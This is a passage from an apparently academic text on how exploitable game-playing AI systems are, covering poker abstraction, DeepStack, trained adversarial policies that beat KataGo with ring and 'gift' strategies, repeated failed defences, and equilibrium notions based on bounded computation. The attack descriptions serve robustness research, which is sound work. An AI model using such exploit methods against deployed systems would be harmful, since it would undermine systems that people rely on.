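Before neural networks, developers of no-limit hold'em programs relied on abstraction, replacing the game with a smaller one that a computer could solve. The smaller game allowed only a few bet sizes, usually fixed fractions of the pot, and grouped hands of similar strength and potential so that the program played every hand in a group the same way. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) estimates that this shrinks the game from $10^{160}$ situations to about $10^{14}$. The developers ran a version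 of CFR until it came close to an equilibrium of the small game, and the program then played that solution in the real one. If an opponent bet an amount that wasn't in the small game, the program treated it as a similar amount that was.

A policy made this way has a small in-class gap, meaning that no deviation the small game allows can gain much against it. A real opponent can bet any amount and play every hand differently, so the full gap may be much larger.

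Waugh and colleagues found in 2009 that a finer abstraction can give a more exploitable policy. This can happen in a variant of rock-paper-scissors where scissors beating paper is worth 5 and the other wins are worth 1. If the small game contains only rock, the program always plays rock, and a real opponent can win 1 per game with paper. If paper is added to the small game, both players always play paper in equilibrium because paper beats rock, and a real opponent can win 5 per game with scissors. Since the real game has value 0, these losses equal the program's exploitability, which the refinement has raised from 1 to 5. It drops to 0 only once the small game contains scissors too.

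In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) ran local best response, the short-lookahead exploiter described earlier, against four programs from the annual computer poker competition, including two that had placed second and third in 2016. Depending on the program, the exploiter won between about 3,300 and 5,100 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750, so each program was at least four times as exploitable as one that always folds.

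The programs' match results did not reveal how exploitable they were. No match among the top three programs of 2016 had a margin above 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Professional players beat Claudico, another program based on abstraction, by only 91 thousandths per hand in 2015. Slumbot also beat Act1 in the competition, even though local best response won more against Slumbot than against Act1.

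Grouping hands together caused most of the losses. Lisý and Bowling knew which bets two of the programs permitted, and the exploiter won more than 4,700 against those programs using only those bets. The programs never had to translate an unfamiliar bet, so translation errors can't explain these losses.

A fifth program distinguished every hand but was exploitable because it considered only pot-sized and all-in bets. A full best response limited to those bets gained 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand, a respectable gap within that restricted game. Local best response won 2,403 thousandths per hand when it could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two betting rounds. When limited to the program's own bets, it lost 536, missing the available gain of 90.

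The result also depended heavily on how Lisý and Bowling set up the search. With all 56 bets available from the first round, local best response won only 619 from the University of Alberta's 2013 program, because it made large bets before it had learned much about the opponent's hand. When the search had to check or call for the first two rounds, it won 5,062. Someone who tried only the first setup would have concluded that the program might well be less exploitable than folding.

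### What DeepStack changed

DeepStack computes its strategy during play instead of storing a solution to a smaller game. At each decision, it solves the part of the game that follows from the actual cards and bets on the table, plays one action from that solution and discards the rest. It doesn't have to translate unfamiliar bets, because the next calculation starts from the real pot.

Solving part of a poker game in isolation is normally unsafe, because the right play depends on which hands each player would have reached that point with. DeepStack therefore keeps two lists from one decision to the next. The first gives the probability of each hand it could hold, given how it has played so far. The second limits what the opponent can expect to win with each hand they could hold. A new solution that keeps the opponent within these limits does not give them a new way to profit.

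Calculating to the end of the game would take too long, so beyond a certain depth a neural network estimates what each hand is worth. Moravčík and colleagues prove that if these estimates have an error below ε and each calculation runs for $T$ iterations of CFR, then

$$\text{exploitability}<k_1\varepsilon+\frac{k_2}{\sqrt T},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the game. As in Deep CFR, the network's error leaves a floor, and ε has to hold wherever the calculation consults the network. In any case, the theorem doesn't cover the program that actually played. To act within seconds, it considers only two or three bet sizes besides all-in when it looks ahead, and Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this voids the guarantee.

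The case for DeepStack is therefore empirical. It beat professional players by a statistically significant margin in a study of 44,000 hands. Local best response lost more than 0.35 big blinds per hand to it, a much better result for DeepStack than the competition programs achieved. But Moravčík and colleagues note that a better search may find DeepStack's weaknesses.

### The attack on KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it, learned by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search, whose size is measured in visits per move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that KataGo is much stronger than any human when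 it uses 4,096 visits.

Wang and colleagues trained exploiters against a fixed copy of KataGo. The exploiters could run KataGo's network on any position, which let them predict its replies during their own search, but they had no access to its weights. Like the exploiter that failed in chess, they started from random weights. To give them a usable learning signal, Wang and colleagues started them against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as they began to win. The exploiter's network also learned from lost games because it was trained to predict details such as which player would own each point on the board.

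Wang and colleagues' first exploiter got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the exploiter was ahead under the computer rules KataGo had trained with. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the exploiter lost all 1,000 games against this version.

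A new exploiter trained against the patched version found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. This exploiter won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits. If both sides played each colour equally often, the value of the game to KataGo would be half a win per game, so it fell about 0.47 short, out of a possible 0.5.

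More search lowered the exploiter's win rate against KataGo, but the rate stayed high. The exploiter won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% of 50 when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the exploiter took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The exploiter loses to amateurs but beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges one kind of position. Other programs make the same error. Without further training, the exploiter won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which are also superhuman. These rates are low, but a player this weak should win almost no games against such programs, and its search still modeled the opponent as KataGo.

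People transferred the strategy much more successfully. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the exploiter's games and then used its strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several more top programs with the same strategy.

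The strategy exposes a much more general weakness than a single losing line, because a person can learn it from examples and use it against several programs. As in chess, a high win rate would mean little if the exploiter had only memorised one line that the program loses. Go players had used KataGo as an opponent and an analysis tool since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before, even though the deviation wins nearly every game.

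### Attempts to repair Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original exploiter then lost all 50 games against a later network that used only 32 visits per move. But after further training against the repaired networks, the exploiter won 47% of 400 games against a version that used 4,096 visits.

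Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. They trained new exploiters against each defended program:

| Defended program | Its visits per move | Exploiter's strategy | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | "Gift" | 91% |
| KataGo trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% |
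| KataGo trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | Ring, separately trained exploiter | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | Ring, same separate exploiter | 4% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | Ring, final-round exploiter | 42% |
| Program with a different type of network | 65,536 | Ring | 78% |

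In the new "gift" strategy, the exploiter gets KataGo to give away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but the rule against repeating a board position forbids the recapture. Training this exploiter took 6% as much computation as training its victim. KataGo's developer then added examples of the gift strategy and a newer ring attack to the training positions. Tseng and colleagues found another ring attack against the May 2024 version.

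For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues automated nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest exploiter in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, then trained the exploiter to beat the new version. With 256 visits, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the exploiter it had just trained on. But an exploiter trained separately, without access to the intermediate versions, still found a ring attack using less than 5% of the defended program's computation. Tests against only the old exploiters would have missed this weakness.

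For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule that fails on large rings. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly. The researchers estimate that their transformer program reaches the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. It was still vulnerable to ring attacks, so convolution isn't the cause. They suspect self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may have little incentive to explore such positions.

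A win rate below 50% doesn't show that a program is exploitable in the strict sense. Two copies of the same program each win half their games, so a player who already has that program doesn't gain by switching to an exploiter that wins 42%. The final-round exploiter therefore did not find a profitable deviation from the nine-round program at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues still count the result as a failure, because they also require a robust program to avoid losing blunders that a human wouldn't make. The blunders suggest that a stronger player who set the same trap could win more than half the games, but a 42% win rate doesn't prove it.

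The experiments show that it is easy to defend against one fixed exploiter but much harder to defend against the next. The defences also made attacks more difficult, especially against programs that search a lot, and both papers suggest that far more adversarial training might eventually work. Finding attacks for the nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as training the defences, so a faster way of finding attacks would help the defender as well.

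### Did anyone claim that these programs were at equilibrium?

The attack on KataGo doesn't refute any theorem, because the proofs that idealised self-play converges to an equilibrium don't cover a deep network trained in KataGo's way. One can also object that KataGo's developer never claimed to have found an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues themselves say that the program must have weaknesses, since optimal play in Go is out of reach.

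Wang and colleagues chose to attack KataGo partly because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They found a cycle in which an exploiter beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary amateurs beat the exploiter. This refutes the informal argument that self-play should remove easy exploits because the program trains against an opponent that improves along with it and punishes its mistakes. It is also evidence against other researchers' argument that such cycles become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger.

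Aiming for an equilibrium does not prevent such failures either. The poker competition programs were close to equilibrium in their small games. In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested several methods based on game theory on *Street Fighter II*, with both players controlling the same character. For each method and each side of the screen, they took the policy with the highest Elo rating, kept it fixed and trained a PPO exploiter against it.

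| Training method | Elo rating, left / right | Exploiter's win rate, left / right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale PPO | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| The game's built-in opponent | 1395 / 1541 | not tested |

In independent PPO, each side trains against the other's current policy. Two-timescale PPO does the same but makes one side learn much more slowly, which in theory leads to an equilibrium under some assumptions. League training, the method behind the StarCraft II program AlphaStar, trains the main policies alongside others trained to beat them.

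Li and colleagues report the exploiter's win rate as exploitability, so a policy at equilibrium would score about 0.5 rather than 0, since the two sides are meant to be equal. Every policy scored far above that. On the left side, the league policy's rating was 600 points higher than independent PPO's, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games. Yet the exploiter's win rate was only two percentage points lower against the league policy than against independent PPO, a difference within the variation between training runs.

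These policies were not especially strong, however. The game's built-in opponent was rated higher than most of them, and people could beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics such as defending and well-timed low kicks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a method's game-theoretic origins don't guarantee low exploitability in a complex game, but it is weaker evidence about superhuman programs than the Go results are. The 2026 thesis *Reinforcement Learning* reprints the same exploiter results, so it doesn't provide a newer measurement.

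McDonald, Tsang and Kerr did make new measurements in *FootsiesGym* (2026), using a much simpler fighting game. They compared two versions of PPO, EMAgnet (which pulls a policy towards a running average of its own past weights), and a method that practises most often against the past versions of itself that it loses to. For each method, they trained five policies, then trained three PPO exploiters against each policy.

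EMAgnet beat both versions of PPO on average over 2,400 games each, but the exploiters trained against EMAgnet earned the highest returns. The evidence for this reversal is only suggestive. After correction for multiple comparisons, EMAgnet's results against exploiters differed significantly only from those of the method that practises against past versions, not from PPO's. McDonald and colleagues also did little tuning and make no firm claim about which method is best.

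Their exploiters may have missed a good deal too. One of the game's special attacks requires a player to hold the attack button for 15 steps in a row and then press a direction. Half of the six actions hold the button and a third release it into a direction, so a random policy gets this right with a probability of

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{15}\times\tfrac13\approx0.00001.$$

The trained policies hardly ever used the attack. The exploiters also learned with PPO, so they probably had the same difficulty discovering it. A policy could be very vulnerable to this attack and still look fairly safe in the test, so McDonald and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds.

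### Why a strong record can hide a large gap

A win record is an average over the opponents a program has played, so it can be excellent even when the worst case is terrible, as long as the worst opponent is rare. In Go, the usual choice of opponents makes this more likely, because people test superhuman programs against professionals and other top programs. A tournament limited to strong players would have excluded the exploiter that beat KataGo, since it loses to amateurs.

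Not every strong program has a large gap. The limit hold'em solution of Bowling and colleagues is strong and very nearly unexploitable, which they confirmed by computing a best response to it. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A program that is strong against ordinary opponents can have a full gap of almost any size, so its strength doesn't give an upper bound on the gap.

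The same goes for DeepNash's results in Stratego. Both Go papers mention its method as a possible way to make programs more robust, but neither tests it. Computing an exact best response is infeasible in Stratego, whose game tree is about $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's.

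## Is "hard to deviate profitably" a guarantee of its own?

KataGo's weakness apparently did its users no harm for years, because nobody knew how to exploit it. As long as no opponent can find a profitable deviation, a player is as safe as if there were none. Economists and computer scientists have used this idea to define several kinds of equilibrium, which count a profile as stable if deviating profitably takes too many resources or is too difficult.

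### Gains too small to pursue

Roy Radner used approximate equilibrium to explain how a cartel can hold together even when everyone knows when the industry will end. In his 1980 paper, *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, firms choose how much to produce in each of a fixed number of periods. If they all insist on best responses, the cartel unravels, because no firm has a reason to limit output in the last period, so none has a reason to in the period before, and so on. Radner assumed instead that firms settle for getting close to a best response. The cartel can then survive in equilibrium for any given length of time, provided the industry lasts long enough compared with the number of firms.

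Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, show how this works in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. They play a known number of rounds, and each cooperates until someone defects, then defects in every later round. If players value the future enough, the only profitable deviation is to defect in the last round, when no punishment can follow. With 501 rounds, each counting for 1% less than the one before, the deviation gains $0.99^{500}\approx0.007$ when discounted to the first round, compared with about 199 from cooperating throughout.

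When the last round arrives, however, the same deviation gains 1, half the payoff from cooperating in that round. Mailath and colleagues therefore propose measuring each gain when the player can take it. By that standard, constant defection is the only ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1.

Exploitability has the same limitation, because it is an average taken from the start of the game. If the cards produce a certain position once in 1,000 games and a policy loses 1 more there than it should, the error adds only 0.001 to its exploitability, but anyone who relies on the policy in that position loses the extra 1.

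Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, give a reason why a player would pass up a gain of ε. In their model, players choose programs, and a player's payoff can depend on how much computation the programs use. An ε-equilibrium becomes an exact equilibrium if switching to another program carries a penalty slightly larger than ε. They find this most convincing when a designer publishes the equilibrium strategy, for instance on a web page, and anyone who wants a different one has to develop it.

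In one of their examples, a single player has to decide whether a long number is prime. A right answer earns \$2, a wrong one costs \$1,000, and giving up earns \$1. Guessing is better than giving up only if the player is more than 99.9% sure. Working out the answer earns \$1 more than giving up, so a sensible player gives up if the computation costs more than that.

Costs of this kind can also leave a game without an equilibrium. Suppose randomising costs extra in rock-paper-scissors. Against any opponent, some single action does at least as well as a mixture and costs less, so neither player randomises. The game has no equilibrium in which neither player randomises, so it has none at all.

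For trained policies, the main difficulty with the model is that Halpern and Pass assume players already know, from experience or analysis, which program is best. Running an exploit against a trained network usually takes little computation, and nearly all the work is in finding it. The model can include this search in the penalty for switching programs, but someone has to supply the figure.

### Players with too little memory

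In 1985, Abraham Neyman instead limited how much players can remember. His survey of the results is *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*. Each player is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the machine's action, and the opponent's action determines which state comes next. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action, needs two states.

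In a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate 99 times and then defect. A machine needs 100 states to do this. While both sides cooperate, the machine receives the same input every round, so if it returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same cycle and never defects. A machine with 99 states must therefore first defect by round 99 or not at all. Defecting in round 99 earns 3, and the last round then earns at most 0, whereas cooperating in both rounds would earn 4. Two tit-for-tat machines are therefore in equilibrium if machines are limited to 99 states, but a machine with 100 states can gain 1 by deviating. The equilibrium result also appears in the University of Illinois' *Rationality and Complexity*, lecture slides on a 1994 paper by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis.

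Papadimitriou and Yannakakis also found a way to sustain cooperation between machines that are large enough to count the rounds. At the start, each player "presents a business card" by playing a random string of actions, which the other must memorise. From time to time, both players must play back a combination of the two cards, and if one gets it wrong, the other defects for the rest of the game. Remembering the cards uses up the states that a player would need to count to the last round. This works for any limit on machine size that grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. The result in Neyman's later paper *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* requires such a limit for only one of the two players.

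A similar result holds when one player is a perceptron, a very simple neural network, and the other is an automaton. According to *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, cooperation in almost all rounds is an equilibrium outcome if both machines are limited enough and the game is long enough. Each type of machine can do things the other can't, so a limit on one doesn't translate directly into a limit on the other.

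Memory limits also affect whether a larger machine can exploit a smaller one in zero-sum games. Suppose two players repeat matching pennies, and the smaller player is limited to $n$ states. The small player can toss a coin $n$ times before the game and then repeat that sequence forever. An opponent who remembers the last $n$ actions can predict every later one, but this takes about $2^n$ states. Neyman reports theorems, partly due to Elchanan Ben-Porath, on how large the opponent must be. The small player secures nearly the value of the game if the opponent's size grows more slowly than exponentially in $n$, but ends up losing almost every round if it grows faster than a certain exponential.

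This is a real guarantee, and its proof relies on no unproved hardness assumption. Its weakness is that nobody can enforce the limit on the opponent's states. For $n=50$, an exploiter needs roughly $10^{15}$ states, which amounts to only about 50 bits of memory. The 100 states that break tit-for-tat take only 7 bits. Gidel and colleagues cite this work as a precursor of their theorem on large and small networks. Like an in-class equilibrium, such results hold as long as the opponent stays within the class.

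### Opponents with too little time

Cryptographers assume that an opponent has limited time to compute. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin brought this approach to game theory in 2000, and *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, 2010) defines the resulting computational Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, no player can gain more than a negligible amount from a deviation computable in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length $n$. For every constant $c$, a negligible amount such as $2^{-n}$ falls below $1/n^c$ once $n$ is large enough.

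The standard example is factoring. Alice multiplies two large primes and sends Bob the product, and Bob wins if he names the primes. If the product is 8,051, he can try small divisors until he finds $83\times97$. Every two digits added to the product make this search about ten times as long. Much faster methods exist, but nobody has published one that runs in polynomial time on an ordinary computer.

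Suppose Alice sends a random product and Bob gives up. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because Bob could win every time by deviating to a program that tries every divisor, so the full gap is as large as it can be. But the profile is a computational equilibrium if every polynomial-time program has only a negligible chance of success.

Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, derive a similar result without banning slow programs. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1, but each player's payoff shrinks the longer that player computes. As this time penalty shrinks, with Bob's computer at most polynomially faster than Alice's, Alice has a winning equilibrium if and only if factoring is hard on average for some kind of number that she can generate quickly.

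The proof of the "if" part turns any successful deviation into a factoring algorithm. Suppose Bob has a program that earns him at least $1+\gamma$ on average, for some fixed $\gamma>0$. He can earn more than 1 only by factoring, and factoring very slowly adds almost nothing because of the discount. His program must therefore factor a fixed share of the numbers reasonably quickly. Running it several times on each number, with a time limit per run, gives an efficient factoring algorithm, which contradicts the assumption that factoring is hard.

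Computational equilibrium has to allow negligible gains from deviating because otherwise a player may have no best response. As *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (2015) points out, a player who can't work out a secret can always guess once more and do slightly better. A player restricted to softmax policies has no best response for much the same reason.

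Even a tiny chance of success can make a deviation profitable if the prize is large enough. A guess at a 128-bit key is right with probability about $3\times10^{-39}$, so with a prize of $10^{40}$ a guess is worth about 29 on average. Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Equilibria*, propose ignoring such gains however large the prize. In effect, their test plays the game $m$ times with the current strategy and $m$ times with the deviation, then compares the two averages. The current strategy passes if the deviation's average is at most slightly more likely to be higher than lower.

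That makes sense for guessing keys, but it is risky for a system whose rare failures do great damage. Suppose an exploit wins a million once in 100,000 games and otherwise changes nothing. It gains 10 per game on average but has slightly less than a 1% chance of showing up in 1,000 games, so a test with $m=1{,}000$ and a tolerance of 0.01 would pass the policy. In ordinary games of fixed size, the formal definition of Psomas and colleagues coincides with Nash equilibrium, so it does count this exploit. But anyone who runs the test has to pick a number of games, and can miss the exploit if that number is too small.

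### How a trained policy differs from a cipher

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. We believe it is because many capable people have spent decades looking for a fast method and failed. The evidence for a trained policy also consists of failed searches, in this case for a profitable deviation, and it would be unfair to dismiss the policy for that reason alone. But cryptographers have several things that the developers of a trained policy usually lack.

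They choose the secret at random each time. Gradwohl and colleagues note that, for any particular message, some program has the correct answer built in. Fortnow and Santhanam show how much this matters with a stronger kind of equilibrium, in which Bob's program may depend on how lightly the game penalizes computation, and so on which numbers Alice is likely to send. Bob can then use an enormous look-up table of factors, and if his computer is sufficiently faster than Alice's, he wins in every equilibrium. The table is no threat in practice, because nobody could build it and Alice can draw a fresh number. A released network, however, stays the same, so an exploit that works in one game also works in the next.

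Computational equilibrium has no clear meaning for a single finished network. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2015) explains that a limit on computation such as polynomial time makes sense only for a sequence of ever larger games. In a single game of fixed size, every exploit is a program with some fixed maximum running time, so the limit rules out nothing. A claim about a sequence of ever larger Go boards, with a new network for each, would tell us little about the network people actually use. Similarly, even if finding best responses is NP-hard in a general class of games, that result concerns the hardest cases and doesn't make any particular policy hard to exploit.

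Cryptographers also tie each new protocol to an old, hard problem. If a proof shows that breaking the protocol would yield a fast factoring algorithm, then every failed attempt at factoring is evidence that the protocol is secure, including attempts made before the protocol existed. The attack on KataGo did not require solving a problem like that. Failed attacks on one network are only weak evidence that another is secure, and retraining produces a policy that nobody has attacked yet. Repaired versions of KataGo stopped the known attacks but soon lost to new ones.

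A cryptographer can usually make an attack harder by using longer numbers. The defender's work then grows slowly, while the attacker's grows much faster if the hardness assumption is right. The nearest equivalent for a Go program is to search more positions before each move. This made KataGo harder to beat, but the exploiter still won most games at the highest search setting.

Cryptographers also specify what the attacker can do, such as how long it may compute and which messages it can see. Many claims about trained policies leave this out, and sometimes the unstated assumption is that nobody will try very hard to find a profitable deviation. Psomas and colleagues distinguish assumptions about the state of the world, such as the hardness of factoring, from assumptions about behaviour, such as most participants being honest. Their theorem carries an equilibrium over from ideal to real cryptography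 only under assumptions of the first kind. We use an equilibrium to determine whether players have a reason to deviate, so we can't start by assuming that they won't look for one.

### Equilibrium relative to a search

A more modest claim is that a profile is stable relative to a particular search, defined by an algorithm, a budget for each run and a smallest gain that counts. The profile is stable in this sense if a single run finds a gain at least that large with probability less than some stated $p$. This claim can be true of one finished network, and it can be tested.

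The result may depend heavily on details of the search. In the local equilibrium of the two-room game, player 2 always plays L but could gain 0.8 by always playing R. Gradient descent from player 2's current policy never finds this gain. If the search starts from a random probability of playing L, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, it finds the gain 90% of the time, because every start below 0.9 leads to R. The same profile can therefore be rated perfectly stable or very unstable, depending on where the search starts.

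Repeated failures give an upper limit on $p$. If 30 independent runs all fail, we can say with 95% confidence that a single run succeeds less than 10% of the time. (At 10%, all 30 would fail with probability $0.9^{30}\approx0.04$.) But 30 failures are also consistent with a true success rate of 5%, and at that rate an attacker who made 100 runs would succeed at least once with probability 99.4%. The limit also doesn't apply to longer runs or to a different algorithm.

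### Judging a learner in hindsight

*Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (Morrill et al., 2021) judges a learner by what it could have gained over its past play from a stated set of deviations, not by how hard it is to deviate profitably. The learner is hindsight rational with respect to that set if the average gain from each deviation shrinks to zero.

The choice of deviation set matters too. The two players who tied every round by both playing rock, then paper, then scissors pass if the set contains only fixed actions. They fail if it also contains deviations of the form "whenever you played this action, play that one instead", because either player could have won every round by replacing rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock.

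In a two-player zero-sum game, hindsight rationality gives a strong guarantee even if the deviation set contains only fixed policies. An equilibrium policy would have earned at least the value of the game on average against whatever the opponent did. So if the set includes one, the learner's average payoff is at least the value minus its average regret. If the average regret is 0.05 after 10,000 games, the learner's total payoff is at most 500 points below 10,000 times the value.

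A regret guarantee protects a player who keeps learning but not a frozen copy, because low regret against past opponents doesn't show how the current weights will do against a new one. The KataGo exploiters attacked frozen copies. A learner that updates a neural network during play could in principle have the guarantee, but its regret bounds would require a limit on the network's errors, as Deep CFR's do.

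### What a search costs

Difficulty can still be a practical deterrent. Suppose a search for an exploit costs 10,000, succeeds with probability 0.2, and then gains 1 per game. Over $N$ games the expected gain is $0.2N$, so the search pays only if the attacker can play more than 50,000 games. In general, with cost $C$, success probability $p$ and gain $g$ per game, the break-even point is

$$N=\frac{C}{p\,g}.$$

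The following table changes one thing at a time, except in the last row. The figures are made up, and the policy under attack is the same in every row.

| Situation | Cost of the search | Chance of success | Gain per game | Games needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 10,000 | 0.2 | 1 | 50,000 |
| Stakes are 100 times as high | 10,000 | 0.2 | 100 | 500 |
| Attacker obtains the weights, which helps the search | 10,000 | 0.8 | 1 | 12,500 |
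| Computation costs a tenth as much | 1,000 | 0.2 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Somebody has published the exploit | about 0 | about 1 | 1 | about 0 |

How hard a policy is to exploit therefore depends on the stakes, the attacker's access and computing power, and the date. Fortnow and Santhanam similarly note that if two players are equally impatient but one has a computer a million times faster, that player can take about a million times as many steps.

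A defender can use the same arithmetic. If the defender would notice the losses and repair the policy within 20,000 games, the expected gain in the original case is only 4,000, and an attacker who cares about money won't pay 10,000 to search for an exploit. This is a sensible reason to deploy an imperfect policy, provided that the repair works and the losses before then are tolerable.

But the calculation assumes that the person who pays for the search is the one who profits from it. Researchers also look for exploits to publish them. At an assumed price of \$2 per GPU-hour, the 2,200 GPU-days behind the main attack on KataGo cost roughly \$106,000. Few people would spend that to win games of Go, but once the researchers had published the attack, other players could use it without training anything. An exploit is also more likely to be found when more groups search for one. If ten groups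 search independently and each has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%.

For most systems too large for an exact best-response calculation, the difficulty of exploiting them is the main protection available, and ignoring it would be a mistake. Making an attack take months of computation instead of an afternoon's work keeps many attackers out. Researchers can also measure this kind of progress, as Timbers and colleagues did by recording how much longer their exploiter took to beat a Go program that searched more.

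Such measurements give at most an upper bound on how hard a policy is to exploit. A successful attack shows that exploiting the policy takes no more effort than that attack did. Neither a successful attack nor a failed one rules out another that would succeed with less effort. A guarantee based on difficulty would need a lower bound on the effort required for every successful attack. Cryptographers can derive such a bound from a hardness assumption, but nobody has an assumption of comparable standing for a trained game-playing network.

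## What is left of the guarantee with several players or partly shared interests?

As the Bach or Stravinsky game showed, an equilibrium policy does not guarantee its equilibrium payoff outside two-player zero-sum games. When players follow policies from different equilibria, a player's payoff can even be far below zero.

Suppose two companies each choose between a new technical standard, A, and an old one, B. The new standard is better if both adopt it, but ruinous for a company that adopts it alone. Each cell gives company 1's payoff, then company 2's.

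| Company 1's action | Company 2 plays A | Company 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4 | −10, 0 |
| B | 0, −10 | 2, 2 |

Both companies playing A is an exact equilibrium, and so is both playing B. Suppose one laboratory trains a pair of networks that settles on A, and another trains a pair that settles on B. No company in either pair can gain by deviating alone. But if company 1 from the first pair meets company 2 from the second, company 1 gets −10. If the network for each company is drawn at random from the two laboratories, the average payoff is −1, compared with 3 when the pairs stay together.

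Company 1 would also get −10 if its own partner switched from A to B. The partner would lose 4 by switching, but a fault or more training could make it switch anyway. Company 1 can protect itself by playing A with probability 1/8. It then earns 0.5 on average whatever company 2 does, which is the most it can guarantee. That policy isn't part of any equilibrium of this game, so finding an equilibrium doesn't help company 1 find it.

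A Nash equilibrium also doesn't cover players who change their policies together. When both companies play B, neither gains by switching alone, but each gains 2 if both switch. With three players, a joint change by two of them can hurt the third. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three toss fair coins, they each average 0 and nobody can improve on that alone. But if two of them always show heads, the third, still tossing a fair coin, differs half the time and loses 1 per game on average, while the others gain 0.5 each. The third player's equilibrium strategy therefore doesn't guarantee an average of 0, even though the game is zero-sum and the equilibrium is exact.

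### What low regret leads to

In a two-player zero-sum game, low average regret for both players puts their average policies close to equilibrium. In other games, low regret leads to a weaker kind of equilibrium, which describes the players' joint behaviour instead of their separate policies.

Let $\sigma$ be the distribution of joint actions over all the rounds played so far. If no player's average regret exceeds ε, then

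$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\sigma}\big[u_i(a_i',a_{-i})-u_i(a)\big]\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every player }i\text{ and action }a_i'.$$

This is the definition of an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a hypothetical mediator draws a joint action from $\sigma$ and tells each player its part. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, nobody gains by ignoring the mediator and committing to a fixed action in advance. A correlated equilibrium also requires that nobody gains by changing action after hearing the recommendation. Learners approach a correlated equilibrium if they also have low regret for not swapping one action for another. The two rock-paper-scissors players who tied every round don't meet this condition, so they reached only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

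Zhang and colleagues define these equilibria and Nash equilibrium with the same formula for the largest gain, changing only the set of deviations and whether the players' actions may be correlated. A Nash equilibrium requires each player to randomise independently. If the two companies alternate between both playing A and both playing B, each averages 3. Against the other company's same moves, always playing A would have averaged −3 and always playing B would have averaged 1, so neither company has any regret and their joint play is an exact coarse correlated equilibrium. If each company instead follows its own average policy, playing A half the time independently of the other, they choose different actions in half of all rounds and average −1. Either could then gain 2 by always playing B, so the separate policies are far from a Nash equilibrium.

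### Exploiters in Diplomacy

Neural policies run into this problem because each network normally outputs only its own player's probabilities. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) had to deal with it in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players simultaneously move armies around a map of Europe. In the no-press version, players can't talk but still need each other's help to win. The researchers' training methods approximate fictitious play, and they prove that a continuous-time form of fictitious play converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium with any number of players.

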